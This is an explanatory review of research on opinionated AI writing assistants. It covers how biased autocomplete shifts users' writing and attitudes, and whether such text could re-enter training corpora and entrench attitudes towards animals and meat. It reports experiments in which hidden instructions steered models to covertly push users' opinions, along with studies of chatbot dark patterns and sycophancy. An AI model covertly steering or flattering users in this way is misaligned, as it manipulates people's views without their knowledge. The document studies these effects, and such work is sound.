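# Opinionated writing assistants, attitudes towards animals and meat, and the return of assisted text to training data

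## How a suggested sentence could reach the next model's training data

Writing assistants are programs that use a language model to suggest, draft or rewrite a person's text. Hundreds of millions of people now draft and refine text with AI, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Text written with an assistant can end up on the web, and developers may later collect it to train the assistant's successors. If the assistant's suggestions favour one side of a question, those later models could learn the same slant. Researchers have raised this possibility about public opinion in general since at least 2023, and it applies equally to attitudes towards animals and eating meat.

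### Models and writing assistants

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. It adds one of them and repeats the step with the longer text, so a few typed words can grow into sentences. After the opening "For a growing child, meat is", the model gives every possible next word a probability. It might give a high one to "an", which leads towards "an important source of iron", and a lower one to "not", which leads towards a different claim. Most software draws from the likely words with some randomness, so the same opening can continue in either direction, but not equally often. A model can favour an opinion by producing one kind of continuation more often than the other.

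Inline autocomplete, one of several forms in which people see these continuations, shows them in grey at the cursor while a person types. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common way that AI suggestions enter people's writing today. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built an inline assistant for an experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. It requested a continuation whenever a writer stopped for three quarters of a second, and the suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the pause began. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing. Writing a text this way is called co-writing.

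A drafting assistant turns a few bullet points, or just a stance, into a paragraph. A rewriting assistant starts from a finished text and an instruction such as "improve". In practice, they differ in how much of the writer's own view is already on the page before the model writes anything.

An assistant is opinionated if its suggestions favour one side of a question more often than the other. This can happen by accident, or designers can arrange it with little effort. Jakesch and colleagues did so by inserting a hidden line of instruction into the text that the model was continuing. The useful measure is the assistant's lean, meaning the direction and size of the difference between the model's average position and that of people who write without it. An assistant that praises beef is opinionated, but it has no lean if people in that country praise beef just as much without it.

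### From a web page to a model

A training corpus is the collection of text, much of it from the web, from which a language model learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and try to improve the balance of topics and sources. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes the corpus, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model each time its output is wrong. A sentence in the corpus thus makes similar sentences a little more probable in the model's later output. The effect of one forum post among billions of examples is far too small to notice, so a significant loop needs a great many people to accept suggestions that express the same opinion.

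After pre-training, developers shape how the model answers through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs that people rate highly and penalise those that people rate badly. Post-training can move a model's answers on a subject well away from the average of its corpus, so a change in the corpus may not affect what users see. It also gives human opinion another route back into the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers treat human ratings as an independent source of truth, although the raters may already have been talking to earlier models.

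Outsiders know only in outline what goes into the leading models. Anthropic describes the training data of its Claude Fable 5 model as a mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and synthetic data (data generated by other models). It lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods. In a summary of the data behind another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says its crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages, collected material between March 2024 and July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of sampled web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. A crawl in those years almost certainly picked up some of this text, but it is unclear how much survived the cleaning, and not every page that contains AI-generated text was co-written by a person.

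Deduplication probably protects less than one might expect, because people tend to reword the suggestions they accept. One participant told Bhat and colleagues, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Software can delete the extra copies if a thousand people accept the same sentence word for word, but a thousand rewordings of it look much like the writing of a thousand people who happen to agree.

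### What a person writes and what a person thinks

Suppose a father is replying in a hurry on a parenting forum. He types "For a growing child, meat is", and the assistant suggests "a necessary part of a healthy diet". He does not believe this. His sister has raised two vegetarian children without trouble. But the suggestion is fluent and roughly on topic, so he presses the tab key. His expressed opinion, the position a reader or classifier would find in his text, is now that children need meat. His attitude, the position he would report in a survey, has not changed.

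Researchers have to measure the opinion in a text separately from the opinion of its writer. Jakesch and colleagues had participants write posts about whether social media is good for society. They paid other people to label the opinion in each sentence, then surveyed the writers about their own views of social media. A text can express a different opinion from its writer's even when no one is careless or dishonest. Röttger and colleagues asked people to edit an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and the writers changed it only 23% of the time. Readers nevertheless judged the resulting paragraphs more politically extreme than those the same people had written alone.

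A developer who collects the forum page gets the suggested sentence but no sign that the father who left it in didn't believe it. Attitudes still matter to the loop, because people don't write everything with an assistant, and what they write unaided next month depends on what they think then.

Psychologists often state a shift in opinion as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the posts received scores between −1 (social media is bad for society) and 1 (it is good). The average score of each assisted group differed from that of people writing alone by about 0.29, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so d was 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, though Jakesch and colleagues call their result large. If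 scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average assisted writer is further towards the model's side than about 69% of those who wrote alone. For an effect of 0.2, roughly the size in the later attitude survey, the figure is 58%.

A person might publish a hundred posts a year, ten of them with an assistant. If those ten shift by 0.5 each, they alone shift the year's writing by 5. If the person's attitude also moves by 0.2, and the ninety unaided posts fully reflect that change, they add another 18. The post counts are invented, and adding the two shifts treats different scales as one. The calculation also assumes that the change of attitude lasts all year, whereas Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably transient. So 18 is close to the most that the unaided posts would add in this example. Still, a small change of attitude could affect a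 person's writing over the year more than a much larger change in assisted text, provided that the change of attitude lasts and the person mostly writes alone.

### The loop as an argument in six steps

In the discussion section of the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues write that models may reinforce views of every sort, "from whether social media is good to whether people should be vegetarians". They add that models that insert views into people's writing make those views more common in future training data, "leading to even more opinionated future models". Bhat and colleagues expect developers to train future models on co-written texts, and similarly warn that "biases may become entrenched over time, causing value lock-in or even model collapse". Value lock-in means that one set of values becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, and model collapse is the decline in quality that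 can follow when models learn from other models' output.

Both teams made these remarks in passing, and neither tested them. Jakesch and colleagues studied a single topic, which they chose partly because opinions about it are not too entrenched, and they say their result may not carry over to topics where opinions are entrenched. Eating meat seems to be one of those topics.

The attitude most often at issue is speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022), including the philosopher Peter Singer, apply the term to AI systems in *Speciesist bias in AI*. Their main complaint is that people treat animals with very similar capacities differently, farming and slaughtering pigs but treating dogs as family. They accept some distinctions between species, since capacities differ and interests differ with them. They argue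 that a model trained on human writing will tend to preserve the unequal treatment of similar animals because it learns from past behaviour. One can use the term "speciesism" without sharing their verdict on the attitude. The loop works the same way in either direction, so an assistant whose suggestions gave animals more weight than most people do could also return its lean to the corpus.

Put as an argument, the loop takes six steps.

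1. An assistant with a lean changes what people write with it.
2. Writing with it changes what they think afterwards.
3. The assistants that people actually use lean one way on animals and meat.
4. People's views on animals and meat can move like this too.
5. People publish the text, developers collect it, and later models learn from it.
6. Each round of collecting, training and release adds at least as much to the lean as it loses.

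Experiments provide direct evidence on the first two steps. Besides the work on social media, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which the attitudes of people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The remaining steps need other kinds of evidence. Even if each of the six steps seems fairly convincing, the whole chain is less certain. If each step has a four in five chance of holding, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is about one in four.

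Not every version of the worry requires all six steps. For speciesist attitudes merely to persist, only the return of text to the corpus (step 5) is needed. Hagendorff and colleagues concede that speciesist patterns in AI accurately capture what a large majority of society thinks and does. A model trained on that society's writing will pick up the attitude, and so will its successor, as long as people keep writing that way and developers keep collecting the text. This would happen even if nobody had ever used a writing assistant.

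Assistants begin to affect how long an attitude persists when public opinion changes. If opinion turned against factory farming while assistants kept suggesting the old phrases, assisted text could keep the older attitude in the corpus after unaided writers had dropped it. This requires that the assistants lean towards the old view (step 3), that the lean gets into what people write about animals (step 1), and that the text returns to the training data (step 5). People don't have to believe the sentences they accept, so this could happen even if both steps about changing minds failed. The attitude would probably still fade, but later than it otherwise would.

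Making the lean larger in later models is much harder than sustaining it. If a round adds exactly as much as it loses, the lean stays the same size, so the loop amplifies it only if step 6 holds by some margin. Writers ignore many suggestions and write plenty of text without an assistant, filters discard pages, and post-training may override what the corpus taught. The lean is therefore likely to weaken with each round unless something adds to it. A lasting change in attitudes (steps 2 and 4) is the obvious candidate, because it also affects what people write without an assistant. Growth is logically possible without such a change. Training might exaggerate the patterns in a corpus, for instance, or developers might add to the lean in post-training, although the growth would then be due more to the developers than to the loop.

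Qiu and colleagues find a similar pair of outcomes in a mathematical model of people and an AI system that learn from each other's stated beliefs. If they trust each other little enough, the feedback loop weakens itself, and everyone's beliefs approach the truth as evidence comes in. Above a certain level of mutual trust, the loop amplifies itself, and the group becomes very confident in something false. Their model concerns quantities that have a true value, though, and it is not obvious that the right attitude to eating pigs is such a quantity.

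## Experiments on writing with a biased assistant

Two papers supply most of the direct evidence that a biased assistant changes what people write and then what they think. Jakesch and colleagues started this line of research with the first, published in 2023, which used a language model that is now several generations old. Four of its five authors also worked on the second, published in March 2026, which covers more topics, uses newer models and measures attitudes better. Other teams have since tested parts of the same idea, with mixed results.

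### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant had to reply in at least five sentences to a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about social media. The researchers randomly assigned 507 participants to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued that social media is good, and 491 to write with one that argued that it is bad.

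Both assistants ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers steered with hidden instructions. An instruction placed before the participant's text told the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials, the model's continuations still followed the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side. The software therefore also inserted a reminder of the assigned side just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete has no such reminder and would presumably follow a writer with a firm view more readily.

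The steering mostly worked. The 500 people who judged the posts also judged a sample of the suggestions. The model took the intended side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested and in 62% of the cases where it finished a sentence the participant had begun.

People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, which ordinarily compares odds rather than percentages. If they are ratios of odds, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the critical one raised the share of critical sentences from 38% to about 55%. The average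 scores fit this reading. If critical sentences had doubled to 76%, the average score on the scale from −1 to 1 would have fallen by at least 0.42, but it moved by only about 0.29, which is still a large change for a few minutes of writing.

The pass-through, meaning the fraction of an assistant's lean that ends up in the text people write with it, is a more useful number for the feedback loop. Jakesch and colleagues do not calculate it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Posts written alone scored about −0.1 on average. The favourable assistant's full-sentence suggestions must have scored between 0.80 and 0.86, so its lean relative to those posts was about 0.9. Posts written with it scored 0.29 higher than posts written alone, which makes the pass-through about a third. The critical assistant had a smaller lean because people writing alone were already slightly critical, and the same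 calculation gives about 0.4. The sentences that people started and the model completed were less one-sided, so counting them would raise both estimates. A range from a third to a half seems fair.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Another 25% mixed their words with the model's, and 11.5% were suggestions accepted whole. About one person in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. Since a little over a third of the sentences contained some of the model's words, accepted text could by itself account for much of the shift in the posts. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because people who already agreed with the assistant's opinion accepted more of its suggestions, and some of them would have made the same points anyway.

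Some participants probably accepted suggestions with the tab key just to finish the paid task quickly. Posts finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, more than the average difference. But among people who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, the difference was still 0.20, or an effect size of 0.34. Participants chose their own pace, however, so slow writers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

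After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked all participants whether social media is, overall, good for society. In the control group, 35% said it is, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, an effect size of 0.22. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by 0.19. Measured in standard deviations, attitudes moved a little less than half as far as the text did.

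Few participants noticed the bias. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it disagreed with them, the figure rose to 30%, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Of the participants it agreed with, 34% thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with only about 20% of those it disagreed with. Most participants also credited the assistant with expertise. Even among those it disagreed with, only 15% said it was not knowledgeable.

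### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues reported the follow-up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both experiments by filing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote short essays about standardised testing in education. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes three groups. One wrote alone. Another wrote with an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing and ran on GPT-3.5, a successor to the 2023 model. The third had no autocomplete but read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects.

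On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. This is hard to compare directly with the 2023 result, but if the standard deviation was a little above 1, as it often is for five-point questions on contested subjects, the effect size was around 0.4, roughly twice the earlier figure. The newer model could explain the difference, or people may hold their views on testing less firmly than their views on social media.

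The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this subgroup is not random. That could distort the comparison, though probably by hiding a shift towards the assistant's position. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the assistant's position than the average participant. However, "accepted nothing" means only that they never pressed the key, and they could still have read an argument and typed it in their own words. A filter that looks for machine-written phrases would also miss such rewording.

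The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests that seeing the arguments does not fully explain its influence. In The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, Choi Kiyeong, a former professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, singled out this comparison as the interesting part. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the biased views into their own text. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in when and how often they met the arguments, since people can easily skim a list before they start, while suggestions keep appearing as they look for something to say.

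In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. According to Dolan, people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while the control group did not.

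Across the two experiments, about three quarters of the participants who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, much as in 2023. None of the topics concerned animals, though one, genetically modified organisms, is related to what people are willing to eat.

### Weak points in the designs

The researchers built assistants far more one-sided than the ones people normally use. Jakesch and colleagues did this on purpose, to find out how language models could affect opinions, and they accept that most deployed models will express less definite views. They argue that the experiment also understates the danger in another way, because participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas real users return to the same model for months, and millions of them share it.

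Both points are fair, but they do not cancel out, because nobody can infer the effect of a weak bias over a long time from the effect of a strong bias over a short one. If the pass-through were a third for a lean of any size, an assistant with a lean of 0.1 would move posts by about 0.03. The margin of error in the 2023 experiment was 0.04, so a study of that size would probably have reported no effect, even though a shift of 0.03 across millions of posts could matter to a corpus. The pass-through could also vary with the size of the lean. A strongly biased assistant might put some writers on their guard, or a weakly biased one might offer so many neutral sentences that the slanted ones rarely come up.

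Paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to make sure that a suggestion says what they mean, as Baumler and Daumé (2024) point out in *When Stereotypes GTG*. They think experiments may therefore overestimate the influence of phrase-length and paragraph-length suggestions. Participants who wrote slowly in the 2023 study were still influenced, which partly answers this concern. Ordinary users may also not take more care, at least with a quick reply on a forum. The 2023 sample was not typical of the country either, with six in ten participants leaning liberal and 57% holding a university degree.

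Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. They also avoided asking the main survey question right after the writing task, and in 2026 the team added the unrelated questions for the same reason. The second 2026 experiment incidentally provided a tougher test, because the researchers told some participants outright that the assistant was biased. Those participants had good reason to show that they could resist it, but their attitudes still shifted.

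The 2023 experiment did not measure opinions before the writing task, because Jakesch and colleagues were concerned that people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. This matters little for the main result, since random assignment makes the groups alike on average. It matters more for the comparisons between participants who already agreed with the assistant and those who didn't. The researchers sorted participants by asking them at the end what they had believed before the task, and these recollections had themselves shifted towards the assistant's view by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants who appeared to have agreed all along may therefore have changed their minds during the task. The 2026 work avoided this problem by recording opinions weeks in advance, which also makes it less likely that a chance difference between the groups will be mistaken for a change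 in opinion.

### What other teams have found

The two teams overlap so much that the second study is not an independent replication of the first. Other teams have produced fairly good evidence on text but less on attitudes. Much of this evidence concerns gender stereotypes, which are useful here because many people hold them without thinking of them as opinions.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 undergraduates write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone. Others had to consult a chatbot at least three times before writing their own final text, and for half of these students the chatbot had hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. Everyone worked in a laboratory so that they could not consult other AI systems.

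The main measure was the share of sentences that a classifier labelled "agentic", meaning that they describe independent, goal-directed or achievement-oriented behaviour. The researchers compared this share in essays about men and essays about women. The gap was 0.34 in the biased chatbot's own essays, 0.12 in essays by students writing alone, and 0.24 in essays by students using the biased chatbot. Calculated as before, the pass-through is about 0.55, a little above the range from the social media experiment. This estimate is rough because each cell had only about twenty essays.

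The biased chatbot made students describe women as less ambitious but barely changed their descriptions of men. Students who used a chatbot with neutral instructions had a gap of just 0.03, smaller than that of students writing alone. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant may weaken writers' own stereotypes. The groups are again too small to be sure, but an assistant can shift what people write in one direction simply by being more neutral than they are.

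Hossain and colleagues also discuss a study that apparently found no such transfer. Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) studied an assistant that helped German-speaking students with peer reviews, and found no significant gender bias in either the suggestions or the students' text. Hossain and colleagues think the assistant probably had no measurable bias to pass on. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of biased assistants. It does show that a writing assistant need not be biased on every subject, so claims that real products are biased about animals and meat need separate evidence.

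Baumler and Daumé's experiment is a stronger test of whether writers simply absorb what a model offers. Its 414 participants wrote short stories, some of them with a tool that offered up to three possible next words, like a phone keyboard. For each story, the tool's suggestions either all followed stereotypes about gender and sexuality or all went against them. In some scenarios, suggesting that a character in a male-dominated profession was a woman increased the number of stories with a woman in that role. But participants overrode suggestions that went against stereotypes much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that kept it in any scenario.

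Single words are a weak form of influence, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier work in which longer suggestions had more effect on the opinions people expressed. Still, the result implies that how much of an assistant's bias reaches the final text depends on the direction of the bias. Writers more readily leave in a suggestion that fits what they already assume. If this also holds for food, people would accept a conventional remark about meat more readily than an unconventional one, and an assistant biased towards convention would influence a corpus more than an equally biased assistant that leaned the other way.

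Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, studied judgements made after the writing was finished. They asked 672 people to assess two equally qualified candidates, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. An autocomplete running on GPT-4o described John neutrally and, depending on the group, described Jennifer neutrally, as warm and friendly, or as confident and decisive. Participants had to request suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them. They accepted about three quarters of the suggestions, and around 40% of the words in the finished evaluations came from the model.

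The wording shifted as intended, and so did some impressions of Jennifer. People whose assistant called her confident and decisive rated her as less warm and less friendly, and fewer of them expected to enjoy working with her. The effects on how competent they thought she was were mostly small and unreliable. Hiring choices barely changed. Jennifer was chosen by 44% of participants in the confident group, 41% in the neutral group and 39% in the warm group, and differences this small could easily arise by chance.

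The salary results are harder to interpret. On average, participants in the neutral group offered Jennifer $984 less than John. In the confident group the difference was $356 and not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as eliminated, but they tested it within each group separately. Finding a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in the other does not show that the two gaps differ.

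Participants rated the candidates while their own evaluations were displayed as notes at the top of the page. Someone who had just written that Jennifer is warm, and could still see the sentence, may have rated her as warm without forming a lasting impression of her. This objection applies less to the Cornell-led studies, whose attitude surveys covered the issue itself, though participants there had also just finished writing. Liu and colleagues found that the number of suggestions a participant saw or accepted had no consistent relation to the salary they offered Jennifer or to whether they hired her, which resembles the 2026 result on people who accepted nothing.

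Together, these studies give good support for the first step of the loop, in which the assistant changes what people write, at least when its bias is strong and consistent. Several teams have found this effect with different tools and in different countries. The second step, in which the change in writing affects what people think, has solid support from one group of researchers and patchy support from others.

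### Warnings and debriefing

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether making people aware of the assistant's bias would reduce its influence. They warned some participants before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in attitudes. The team had expected otherwise, since similar measures have had some success against misinformation. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor and co-author of both papers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Science News reports that one of the notices resembled the disclaimers on existing products, which tell users that the model can make mistakes.

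In an interview with Dolan, Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning has to appear in the moment, next to the biased suggestion. She also said the experiments could not show why writing with the assistant changes attitudes, which makes it difficult to design a remedy.

Studies of chatbots give her idea some limited support. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways of protecting people from "dark patterns", or manipulative chatbot tactics. Warning people at the moment of manipulation made them less likely to comply, but it did not make them measurably more aware of the manipulation or more likely to flag it. Neither adding a step meant to force people to think nor teaching them about the tactics in advance raised their awareness.

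Labels have worked less well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) concerns chatbots that flatter users and take their side. A plain notice that the adviser was an AI system had no effect. More detailed labels, describing the flattery and its consequences, changed how people saw the chatbot but not how far they followed its advice. The researchers suggest that a label appeals to deliberate judgement, while flattery may work through the feeling of being understood. Autocomplete offers little of that feeling, so the reasons for failure may differ, though the outcome is much the same.

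*Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which a few exchanges with politically biased chatbots shifted the opinions of people from either party. People who knew more about AI may have been a little less affected. As a precaution, Naaman turns to AI only after writing down what he thinks. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested this, but it would at least mean that the first version of the argument was his.

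To keep the assistant's bias out of a training corpus, a warning would have to protect people's attitudes and also make them delete or rewrite the suggested sentences.

### How long the shift lasts

Participants in the 2023 study spent an average of 5.9 minutes on the task, so the researchers measured attitudes within minutes of the writing. Jakesch and colleagues expected the change in attitudes to fade and thought it no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They contacted participants again, and 1,469 completed a follow-up task that explained the experiment and linked to a neutral overview of the arguments about social media. The paper reports only comments on the research from this follow-up, not whether opinions had shifted back.

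The 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects. The opinions recorded weeks earlier are a baseline, so they don't show how long the change lasted. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift persists over weeks or months, or whether repeated use makes it larger.

The closest evidence comes from conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study from the University of Hong Kong, reports that changes in young adults' moral values were still present 14 to 16 days after they talked with a chatbot. This gives some support to the idea that such shifts can last, particularly because moral values are closer to attitudes towards animals than an opinion about fracking is. But only 47 people took part in the follow-up. Chatting also differs from co-writing, since a chatbot can answer objections, while an autocomplete usually just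 finishes the sentence.

How much an assistant could add to future training data depends heavily on how long the change in the writer's attitude lasts. In the earlier example of a person who publishes a hundred posts a year, ten of them with an assistant, a change that lasted all year added 18 through the unaided posts and 5 through the assisted ones. If each assisted post instead changes the writer's attitude by 0.2 for two weeks, and these periods do not overlap, the attitude is shifted for 20 weeks of the year and the unaided posts add about 7. If the change lasts only a day, they add about 0.5, and nearly all of the assistant's influence on the corpus comes from the assisted posts.

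## Why suggestions change what people write and think

How long a change of attitude lasts probably depends on what caused it. A writer who picks up a new argument from a suggestion may remember it for years, while one who went along with the suggestion to finish a paid task may drop the view by the evening. Jakesch and colleagues call it latent persuasion when a model influences people by making some views easier to express than others. They discuss three possible explanations for how a view that was easy to write becomes one the writer holds: the suggestions contain new information, people defer to the assistant, or people's own behaviour shapes what they come to believe.

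### Information, deference and behaviour

In the 2023 experiment, posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and by about as much at the start as at the end. If suggestions persuaded people by giving them arguments they had not considered, opinions should have shifted gradually as people read more of them. People who wrote alone tended to begin with two favourable sentences about social media, then turn critical and stay critical. Assisted posts followed a similar course but were more favourable or more critical throughout, depending on the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues take this pattern, along with how few participants noticed the bias, as a sign that new information does not fully explain the shift. The 2026 finding that autocomplete moved attitudes more than a list of the assistant's arguments also suggests this.

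The first sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what people wrote, not what they believed then. If people accept slanted suggestions at a steady rate, their text will be equally slanted throughout, whether their opinions change slowly, all at once or not at all. To find out when attitudes change, researchers would have to interrupt people as they write and ask them, which might itself affect their answers.

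Deference would mean that people give the suggestions extra weight because of where they come from. Most participants credited the assistant with expertise, which Jakesch and colleagues take as support for normative influence, in which people adjust their opinions to meet others' expectations and gain acceptance. But someone who believes an expert wants to be right rather than to be accepted. Participants also had little reason to seek acceptance in this experiment, since the researchers presented the assistant as a tool, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to it. Trust in its expertise is a more plausible explanation. If that trust drives the shift, the people who rate the assistant most highly should change their opinions most. That pattern would still be hard to interpret, because people also tend to think well of an assistant that already agrees with them.

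The behavioural explanation draws on the social psychologist Daryl Bem, who held that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, according to the encyclopedia entry *Self-Perception Theory*. Someone who has just written that social media brings families together may conclude that they are fairly positive about it. This should happen mostly to people who had no firm opinion beforehand.

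Psychologists have long used cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts or acting against a belief, to explain why people with firm opinions change them. One way to relieve the discomfort is to change the belief. In the usual test, people write an essay for a position they reject, for example that tuition fees should rise. Researchers tell some of them that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. Those who felt free to refuse can't excuse the essay as something they had to write, so their attitudes should change more.

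Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Writing against one's own view shifted attitudes more than writing a neutral essay. Stressing the freedom to refuse made no significant difference, though the dissonance explanation predicts one. Perhaps people who have to think of arguments for the other side find some of them convincing.

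*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalysed the same data using participants' own reports of how free they had felt. Attitudes moved toward the essay's position only among those who reported a high degree of freedom. This would matter for co-writing, where people know they can reject any suggestion. However, the feeling of freedom was not randomly assigned, and people who came to agree with the position may have felt less pushed into defending it as a result.

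Some people's views shifted in the 2026 experiment even though they accepted none of the suggested words. A behavioural explanation fits them only if they had reworded the assistant's arguments, which is arguably a stronger kind of behaviour than pressing a key to accept a suggestion.

### What writers do when a suggestion appears

Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain immediately after they had written a post, again about social media, with an assistant that argued for one side. A replay tool reconstructed each session from the recorded keystrokes, so the interviewer could stop when a suggestion appeared and ask what the person had been thinking. Participants still had to rely on memory, but only minutes had passed and they could see the session replayed. The researchers call the pattern they found reactive writing and divide it into three stages.

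In the attention capture stage, the suggestion interrupts the writer's own thinking. People usually begin by recalling experiences and things they have read, then look for words. Suggestions tended to arrive before they had finished, because the software cannot distinguish a writer who is thinking from one who is stuck. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

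The next explanation is agreement-governed inclusion, in which writers ask whether they agree with the sentence on the screen instead of asking what they think. They accept sentences easily on this basis. One person accepted sentences because they didn't contradict anything he or she had planned to say. Another had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Good prose also made people more willing to accept suggestions. One participant took the vocabulary as a sign of someone who had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began pressing the tab key without reading to the end. This looks like deference to expertise, though the polished writing was the only evidence of it.

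The last stage is post-hoc personalisation, in which writers adapt the accepted text to their own voice and experience. One participant accepted a generic sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt the need to explain why it was true, and did so with a personal story. The same person deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they doubted that the good outweighed the bad. They meant this to qualify the claim, but a reader could easily find the shorter sentence more emphatic.

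Bhat and colleagues suspect that much of the persuasion happens as writers personalise the suggestions. They draw on theories of self-persuasion, according to which people are influenced more by arguments they produce or elaborate themselves than by arguments from someone else. On this account, information and behaviour work together, because the assistant supplies the claim and the writer finds reasons for it. Dissonance plays a smaller role here than in the essay experiments, since most people accepted sentences they already agreed with or at least didn't object to.

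Nineteen people's accounts of their own thoughts can't establish any of this, and some of the accounts were probably wrong. One person denied having been influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". That shows only that the person could reject suggestions, and the assistant still determined which ideas there were to accept or reject.

### The logs of 1,291 sessions

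To see whether the same pattern appears on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. Because the new analysis uses data from that experiment, it can help explain the result but does not replicate it, and anything unusual about the participants or the assistant will be present in it too.

Assisted writers took an average of 31% of their text from the suggestions but needed only about 7.5% less time, finishing in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. The median assisted writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word post and saved about 10%. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session, and nobody was writing during that time because they disappeared when typing resumed. People also pause when they write alone, and the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds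 during the control group's pauses. They attribute the remaining 40 seconds or so to reading and judging suggestions. They regard this as a minimum, because assisted writers may have spent some of the other 72 seconds reading rather than thinking.

They then used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. In sessions with the critical assistant, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. The researchers repeated the comparison after removing every word the writer had accepted from the assistant.

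| Relation between suggestions on a topic and writing on it | All text | Self-written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on the topic per suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about the topic after at least one suggestion, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

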